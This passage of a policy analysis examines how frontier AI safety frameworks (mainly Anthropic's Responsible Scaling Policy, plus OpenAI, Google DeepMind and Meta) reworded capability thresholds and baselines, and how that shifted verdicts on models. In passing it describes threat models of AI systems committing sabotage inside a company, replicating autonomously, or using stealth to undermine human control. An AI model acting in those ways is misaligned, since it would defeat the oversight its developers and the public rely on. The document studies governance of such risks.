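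The checks above also give reason for refusal if they show that the reference models all score far from the limit, that models from different developers lead to conflicting conversions, or that the margin of error exceeds the tolerance the drafters set in advance. Another reason is a change in the risk claim, such as from attacks by one agent to attacks by a team.

Similarly, no model designed a useful evaluation in the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, and a success rate of zero can't be used to link the two test suites. If a standard needs a threshold for this kind of research, its drafters have to decide what a useful result would mean for the risk.

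One way to set a new threshold is the Angoff method from educational testing. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimate their chance of answering each question correctly. For a safety standard, the experts would imagine a model that is only just capable enough to make the risk claim false. If a suite has 80 tasks and the experts' estimates add up to 28, the limit is 28 of 80, or 35%.

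These estimates need checking, because a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. The experts may assume that a model that can complete a difficult attack can also handle all the easy steps, when it fails some of them. Evaluators can test the proposed limit by having several models that score near it attempt a realistic version of the harmful task in a secure environment. If a model that scores 25% on the suite succeeds, a limit of 35% is too high.

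The drafters should still publish the linked estimate, with its margin of error, if they could calculate one. For example, if they set a new limit of 45% when the linked value was 32.5%, plus or minus 4.6 points, the new limit may be right, but it is looser than the old one by more than the link's uncertainty can explain. They would then have to justify the difference with evidence about the risk and classify the change as substantive.

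## Rewording a capability threshold: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Most thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are written in words rather than as numerical scores, so drafters who reword one cannot convert an old score to a new one. They can still ask whether the same model would be judged differently under the old and new wordings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record for making this comparison. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for most of the changes. Version 3.4 was still the latest on 6 November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

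### Version 2.0: from fixed tests to an argument

Version 1.0 relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced them with an "affirmative case", in which staff have to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand.

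Nobody can say in general whether this made the standard stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept the approach, required staff to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they could show it was far enough below. Staff could therefore have to apply safeguards to a model that passed every fixed test if the evidence was thin, but they could also forgo safeguards after a failed test if they had a good explanation for the result. The verdict now depended on how the people making the case interpreted the threshold, which can allow the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described.

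The difficulty became visible in February 2026. The AI R&D-4 threshold applied to a model able to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. Read strictly, version 2.2 would have counted a failure to rule it out as a crossing. Without declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which covers much of what the policy would have required after a crossing.

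Version 2.0 also changed the requirements for models capable of "autonomous replication", meaning that they could spread and keep themselves running without human help. Under version 1.0, such models needed the stronger safeguards of ASL-3, one of Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still learning about the threats, and had since concluded that such capabilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

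A model with only those capabilities would get different verdicts under the two versions, so the change was substantive. It loosened the standard, but it was not drift, because Anthropic announced it and gave a reason based on the risk itself. It probably didn't change the verdict on any actual model, since all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 in May 2025. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, an earlier version of the threshold that caused most of the trouble in 2026.

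#### Testing rules and admitted lapses

Version 2.0 lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving the tests. A fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms, still triggered an earlier assessment.

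That is a good reason, but the drawbacks of a longer interval grow as progress speeds up. At the 2026 pace, the time horizons that METR measures grow by 78% in three months and more than triple in six.

Anthropic also removed two numerical requirements. One was to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and the other was to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Testers instead had to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary and estimate informally how much capability further training might add. Anthropic thought that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

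Along with the new version, Anthropic admitted four lapses under the old one:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
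- Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the elicitation lapse by tracking such gaps systematically, and to the other three by changing the policy. Under version 2.0, the late evaluation would have been on time and the missing buffer would not have been a lapse.

The lapses are weak evidence for the amendments, because an organisation would rewrite a rule it had broken whether the rule was bad or just inconvenient. We can infer almost nothing about whether three months is too short from a test that ran three days late. Anthropic's experience of rushed testing is better evidence, because it would have been a reason to lengthen the interval even if every test had been on time.

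### Changes that Anthropic called minor

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, and AI R&D-5, for models that cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. In March 2025, Anthropic described the revision as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds need safeguards beyond ASL-3. However, the revision is substantive under the verdict-flip rule, because a model can cross the new weapons threshold without crossing any threshold in version 2.0.

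Version 2.1 also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the level below. The company argued that thresholds do not group neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise covers more thresholds but starts later, because the old one required the next tests to exist before they could be needed.

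Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed the safeguards rather than the capabilities that trigger them. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic's defences must stop. Before version 2.2, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A security system that stops outside thieves but not a skilled employee would meet the standard only under the new wording.

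Anthropic argued that the threats behind ASL-3 do not call for protection against the few employees able to steal a model. Its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of users might get access to a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on any topic, is more likely than theft to give them that access, so those few employees would not change the risk much. Its concern about automated research was that the AI itself might commit sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft.

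The argument is reasonable for the weapons threat, though a stolen model could also end up with many users if the thief published it. The timing is harder to defend. Version 2.2, which narrowed the standard, took effect on 14 May. Anthropic first had to meet the standard eight days later, on 22 May, when it activated ASL-3 for the release of Claude Opus 4. In the changelog entry, Anthropic did not say whether its defences would have met the earlier wording. Confirming that they would have, if that was true, would have removed most of the suspicion. If they would not have, the change decided whether Anthropic could release the model on schedule, and it was misleading to call it "a minor revision" to a footnote.

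### The rewrite and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the policy and ended the company's unconditional promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. Its thresholds omit two things that version 2.2 included. The first is radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helped a novice only with those would cross a threshold in version 2.2 but none in version 3.0. The second is AI R&D-4, so a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, but could not greatly speed up AI progress, would no longer cross a threshold for automated research. A separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage would cover some of the same models. Anthropic noted that it might be sensible to add earlier and more easily measured research thresholds, which is what AI R&D-4 had been.

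In May 2026, version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording, still present in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model has to substitute for scarce human expertise. A well-funded team with recent PhDs could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world if the team had only the best AI models of 2023. The harm need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

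One of the two main changes makes the threshold harder to cross, and the other makes it easier. If a model saves an expert team months of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist, the model crosses only the old threshold. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, crosses only the new one. In its changelog entry, Anthropic gives a single reason for both changes, that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

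The new wording is easier to apply. "Significantly help" could cover anything from a good literature search to a complete design, whereas reviewers can at least ask specialists whether a model does their job. But a list of example models, with the verdict on each under both wordings, would have shown readers that the threshold now required more help from the model but less harm. Because Anthropic gave one reason for both changes, readers can't tell whether it weighed the trade-off or simply redrafted the paragraph.

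### The automated research threshold

Anthropic worded the threshold for automated research in three ways within five months. The threshold applies to AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and the wordings differ in how the company decides whether AI has reached that point.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
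|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years of progress in one year | Double the rate of progress, observed or expected | As in 3.1 |
| Baseline | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That rate, or the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations before AI helped significantly, whichever is higher |
| Role of AI | A model "could" bring this about | Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling | As in 3.1 |
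| Outlook | No condition | Continuing the trend "could" bring even greater acceleration | Continuing the trend "seems likely" to do so |
| Other way to cross | None | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | As in 3.1 |

#### What doubling means

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. In a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

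A year at *r* times the normal rate multiplies effective compute by 9^r. A reader who mistakenly doubled the yearly gain instead of the rate would expect 18-fold growth, which would put the threshold at about 1.3 times the normal rate (ln 18 / ln 9) instead of twice.

Confusing progress with productivity would lower the threshold much further. In Anthropic's example, if computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). Since 27 is 3³, they have to improve at three times their normal rate. Cotra arrives at a similar figure, two to three times, and then calculates how much faster researchers would have to work. Research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra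 guesses that sustaining the pace now takes about a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. These estimates are rough, but researchers would clearly become twice as productive long before AI progress doubled.

Among other changes, version 3.1 clarified that the threshold refers to progress. Anthropic explained that it had always meant this, but that some people could have read version 3.0 as referring to productivity. The clarification was fair, because "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" is hard to read as a statement about productivity. But the same edit replaced a fixed baseline with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and added replacing all researchers as another way to meet the threshold. On its updates page, Anthropic presented version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, but it acknowledged "some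 substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's own changelog.

#### The case that version 3.4 settled

Suppose progress without AI falls to half its normal speed, perhaps because new ideas have become harder to find, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but progress is no faster than before. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 3-fold a year without AI and 9-fold with it.

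Let *g* be the actual rate of progress, *c* the rate without AI, and *h* the fastest sustained rate before AI helped significantly. The doubling condition in version 3.1 is

*g* ≥ 2*c*

and in version 3.4 it is

*g* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*)

With *h* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, the condition holds in version 3.1 and fails in version 3.4. The next table adds three more cases, on the assumption that *h* also equals the average pace from 2018 to 2024 and any other conditions hold.

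| Case | Rate without AI | Actual rate | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restores normal progress | 0.5 | 1 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| AI triples slowed progress | 0.5 | 1.5 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| AI doubles normal progress | 1 | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| More computing power does half the work | 1.5 | 2 | Unclear | Not met | Not met |

Version 3.4 therefore gave the disputed case the same verdict as version 3.0. The last case is unclear under version 3.0 because that wording doesn't specify how much of the speed the model itself must cause. Version 3.1 seems to have tightened the threshold by accident, while its drafters were concentrating on the confusion with productivity. If Anthropic had published just these four cases with version 3.1, someone would probably have noticed the problem in April instead of July.

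Compared with version 3.1, though, every change to the threshold in version 3.4 makes it harder to cross. Taking the higher of two baselines can only raise the threshold, and "seems likely" is a stricter standard than "could". Anthropic said it wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. It argued that if progress is constant or slowing, one could expect that trend to continue, because other factors may keep cancelling out AI's contribution. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

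The argument fits that aim, but it makes crossing the threshold depend on a company's chip supply as well as its models. Two companies could have identical models that double the pace of research. One has plenty of chips and would have progressed at the normal rate without the models, so it crosses the threshold. The other is short of chips and would have progressed at half that rate, so it does not. If the second company then received more chips, its progress could jump to twice the normal rate within months, although its models would be no more capable. A threshold meant to give early warning should be crossed before the chips arrive.

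One argument for version 3.4 is that Anthropic can measure *h*. It can only guess at *c*, the rate without AI, and a company that prefers one verdict could adjust the guess. Requiring progress to double against both rates protects against an estimate of *c* that is too low, which would lead the company to declare a crossing too soon, but not against one that is too high.

### The verdicts

In its risk reports, Anthropic states whether its models have crossed these thresholds. METR published its first review of one in May (METR, 2026), covering the section on automated research in the February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions and answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic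 had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR also objected that the report's argument didn't account for models substantially accelerating research before they could fully automate it. This mattered because the version 3.0 threshold was about acceleration, and a model that can't replace a researcher may still help researchers work twice as fast.

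#### August: just below two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated research threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into production, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company also downgraded its February verdict in the August report.

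The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa considers the gap between the public and private versions the main issue.

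On Anthropic's example figures, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate means 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No method of measuring AI progress can reliably distinguish the two, so the result depended on what Anthropic had to do when it was unsure. Under version 2.2, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Since version 3.0, it has considered the research threshold met only if it determines that the criterion holds. The same uncertain estimate would probably have counted as a crossing under the first rule, but it did not under the second. This shift in the burden of proof may matter more than any change to the definition of doubling, but it is easy to miss because it is in the text surrounding the threshold.

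Version 3.4 may also have affected the verdict. It took effect on 8 July, and METR's review concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. If the factor of 1.97 compares current progress with the past rate, progress without AI would only have had to slow by 1.5% for the doubling condition in version 3.1 to hold. Under version 3.4, such a slowdown no longer counts toward the threshold. Anthropic attributes the change to issues raised in discussion, and nothing public suggests that it had this report in mind. But it changed the rule when its own estimate was close to the limit, which is when outsiders have most reason to want the verdict under both wordings.

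*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, raises a different objection, that Anthropic concedes several criticisms in its report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Mowshowitz also observes that Anthropic's thresholds had gone from simple statements to more specific ones. The extra detail mostly concerns quantities that only Anthropic can estimate, so it does little to make verdicts easier to check, as specific wording should.

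#### November: plausibly crossed

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by 15 July. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a model can cross well before becoming dangerous.

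METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the acceleration itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

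The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR thought the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

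The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. An outsider who could test only released models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

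News reports focused on the simple version, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP (2026) led with this). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra summarises the doubling condition as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On that measure, an estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval is as close to two as anyone could establish.

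But version 3.4 also requires progress to reach twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, which is harder to satisfy on METR's figures. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be 1.18, and actual progress would be about 1.6 times that rate (1.9 ÷ 1.18). With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach almost 2.7 times its past rate to be double the rate without AI.

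This calculation takes "without AI" to mean that the AI systems had never contributed. The phrase could also mean that Anthropic lost them today. Its researchers would then face the harder problems left after a year of rapid discovery, so they might progress more slowly than in 2024. On that reading *c* falls below 1, and the old rate becomes the relevant baseline, as in Cotra's summary. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy which reading it means, and the same evidence gives 1.6 under one and 1.9 under the other.

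Version 3.0's wording, from February 2026, would very likely have given a crossing by October, while the July wording left room for argument. Version 3.0 used the average pace from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress in METR's comparison period was at least 6% faster than that, a factor of 1.9 relative to METR's period is more than two relative to the baseline. METR's time horizons suggest the difference was larger than that, since they have grown much faster since 2023 than over the longer trend. This is only a rough indication, because time horizons and the capability index measure different things.

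Outsiders can't resolve the argument, because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern, especially for a threshold about the speed of AI development. But the public figures of 1.9 and 80% are just the part of the case that METR was free to publish, and the redacted part could be stronger or weaker.

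Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors, in the papers for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has been able to declare the threshold met as soon as it expects progress to double, before it has measured the doubling. This is sensible for an early warning, because waiting to measure a doubling over a full year could delay the warning by up to a year. But it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because a change in Anthropic's forecast can trigger or delay the declaration while every published score stays the same.

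Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold. The rule does not apply if Anthropic judges that it is just below the threshold, so the company's own interpretation of an uncertain number determines whether it must show outsiders the evidence for that interpretation. Anthropic gave METR extensive access in 2026 even though the company's August verdict had not triggered the requirement. A safer rule would require the review whenever the estimate's margin of error includes the threshold, as it did in August.

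## Choosing a fixed or a moving baseline for risk

Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares AI progress with a past rate. Thresholds for misuse also need a baseline, because they concern how much a model helps people beyond what they could already do. Drafters can choose a fixed or a moving baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum describes both. Under a static standard, a company compares every model with what was available in the same year, such as 2023. Under a marginal standard, it estimates how much risk a model adds to what is available when the model is released, including rivals' models.

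A marginal standard can loosen while its text stays the same, because each release changes the comparison for the next. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Suppose three developers take turns releasing models, and each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one then available. If they all use the full allowance, the risk grows by a third in every round:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
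|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases so far | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Risk of the riskiest model | 1 | 1.33 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 3.14 | 4.18 |

If each release raises risk by 10% over the previous level, risk after 15 releases is about 4.2 times the starting level (1.1¹⁵), yet every developer can truthfully report a 10% increase. A 10% limit measured from the starting level would fail the second release, which reaches 1.21 times that level.

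Risk grows faster with more developers. Five developers would reach 10.8 times the starting level in five rounds. If the allowance were halved to 5%, three developers would still double the risk in that time. These figures are a worst case, because real developers may not use the whole allowance.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem but has its own drawbacks. The Forum points out that a company that keeps to one can fall behind less careful rivals, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison also gets harder to make over time. To measure a model's help against the tools of 2021, researchers need a control group that uses no AI, which is difficult now that ordinary search engines return AI-written answers. To compare it with the models of 2023, someone has to keep those models running.

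### Competitor clauses

A framework can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide which safeguards it needs. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) does this. It compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. It compares a model's effect on OpenAI's research with what the company's researchers could do in 2024. But once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection.

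Under the conditions the Forum lists, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81% and still meet this condition, while letting through 19 times as many attempts as before. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk. But that condition again requires a marginal judgment, so each of a series of small relaxations could satisfy it.

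Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure. A footnote in version 3.1 defines "additional" harm from misuse as harm beyond that in a world without generative AI, which is a fixed baseline. However, when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind treats its own release as less likely to add much risk. The company does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against models that automate AI research or escape oversight. For those risks, it considers rivals only when deciding how well to protect the model from theft.

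Clauses like these can also loosen through rewording. In June 2025, the Forum quoted Google's conditions for lowering its recommended security, which required the model to be no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. In version 3.1, the corresponding example requires only that comparable public models have weaker security. A rival's model that had contributed to a disaster could justify lower security under the new wording but not under the old. Google DeepMind doesn't mention this change in its list of revisions, which gives only dates for the versions before 3.1.

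Anthropic widened its exception more openly. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which is a description of ordinary competition. Like OpenAI, Anthropic promised to stay more careful than the rival, and also to press the US government to act.

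| Framework | Baseline for the capability threshold | What rivals' models can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | 2021 for biological and chemical weapons, 2024 for AI self-improvement | The safeguards required |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, and the security required |
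| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | 2023 | The safeguards required |
| Microsoft and Amazon (as of June 2025) | Tools available at the time | Whether the model crosses the threshold at all |

The approach in the last row is the most exposed to drift. Microsoft compares a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon checks whether a model provides help beyond what public research and existing tools offer. If rivals' releases raise that baseline enough, a dangerous model never crosses the threshold, so the company has nothing to declare or explain. OpenAI would at least have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards.

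### Baselines hidden in the wording

A threshold can have a moving baseline without mentioning rivals. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up operations. Unlike the biological threshold, it gives no date for its baseline. If another company's model has already removed a bottleneck, one could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists. Adding "as of 2024" would settle the question.

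Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the same problem. A model crossed a threshold if it would "uniquely enable" an attack that Meta had identified as potentially catastrophic. The Center for AI Policy objected, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. If two companies' models can each guide a novice through the same attack, then on a literal reading neither uniquely enables it, so neither crosses the threshold.

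In April 2026, version 2 of Meta's framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to". Meta defines a substantial contribution as a material factor in the outcome, whereas a uniquely enabling model is an "essential controlling factor". The new threshold is stricter because the second of two equally capable models would now cross it. Meta still uses the old phrase in one part of its definition of critical risk, which covers deployments whose danger it cannot reduce.

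Meta also changed what counts as a "net new" risk, meaning one that existing tools could not already produce. According to the Forum, the first version counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI. But Meta's glossary still lets the control group in an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, use existing AI models. Suppose 5% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, 30% with a rival's model and 35% with Meta's. If the control group uses the rival's model, as the glossary allows, the measured gain is five percentage points. Under the "net new" definition, the comparison is with novices who have no AI, and the gain is 30 points. Readers therefore need to know which tools the control group had to interpret the result.

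### What the revisions covered and required

The baseline also affects which risks a framework covers. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is net new, meaning it was not already possible with existing tools, and meets four other tests, including severity and measurability. If "existing tools" included current AI models, a dangerous capability would stop being net new once several companies had it, and the framework could drop that risk category just as the danger became widespread. OpenAI and Meta both prevent this by excluding advanced AI from the baseline.

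OpenAI narrowed its coverage in other ways in April 2025. It split its category for autonomous models and kept only one part of it, AI self-improvement, among the closely tracked risks. The abilities to act for long periods without direction and to replicate became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting capability thresholds. Nuclear and radiological threats have the same status. OpenAI also dropped persuasion because it judged that the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, and society could hardly adapt to that after the fact.

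Harmful manipulation has since returned in other standards. In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added an exploratory threshold for it (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices fit California's law and the European Code of Practice. Its contents list includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore assesses this risk under the new document but not under the Preparedness Framework, so a "below High" verdict in the Preparedness Framework does not cover manipulation.

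Google DeepMind's version 3.1 mostly tightened the framework. It added "tracked capability levels" below the existing critical levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk. Only a critical level requires a full safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For misuse, the comparison with rivals' models also applies at the tracked level.

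Under Meta's revised wording, more models cross a risk threshold, but the consequences of crossing one are milder. The response to critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to high risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases, Meta may proceed once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Whether the revision is looser overall depends on how good that validation is. If it is unreliable, more models will cross a threshold and still reach the public.

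OpenAI kept a stop rule, and in August 2026 one of its models may have triggered it. Version 2 of its framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out such capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet them, while the rest could continue. The announcement leaves open whether these controls were the safeguards that the framework required, and whether "cannot rule out" counted as crossing the threshold.

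Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considered the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, a poor fit for its current systems. It had also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, as well as its largest training run. New monitoring added roughly 20% to computing costs. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) links the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI may well have learned something from Astra that justifies new rules, but as with Anthropic's research threshold, outsiders will need to see the verdict under both the old and new versions.

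### Anthropic's separation of promises from recommendations

Anthropic made the largest change of this kind in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptable. The new version lists safeguards in two groups. Anthropic plans to keep the first group whatever others do, including its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The second group is recommendations that it thinks would manage the risk if the whole industry followed them. Protection against theft by state-level attackers, for example, moved to the second group.

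Williams and Freund point out that the old promises were never fully unconditional, because of the exception for careless rivals. But Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could produce the same safeguards in many situations, but when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the new rule leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did.

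Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem. The total risk depends on every leading developer, so a company that slows down alone may only let less careful ones take the lead and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that thresholds had done little to persuade others to act. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have not settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. The US government has also become more concerned with competitiveness than with safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable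 state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report. This makes it harder for managers to rely on the comparison quietly, but the two checks are not fully independent because the trust elects most of the board. The requirement also applies only if Anthropic itself decides that marginal risk played a part. Since May, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has compared a model's help with a world that has only the best models of 2023, so rivals' later releases can't raise that baseline. But the baseline is fixed only for the capability test, and Anthropic can still take rivals into account when it decides whether to proceed.

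Competition can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can adopt them at similar cost. The cost condition limits this promise because the safeguards that matter most for highly capable models are likely to be expensive.

### Would a lone pause reduce the risk?

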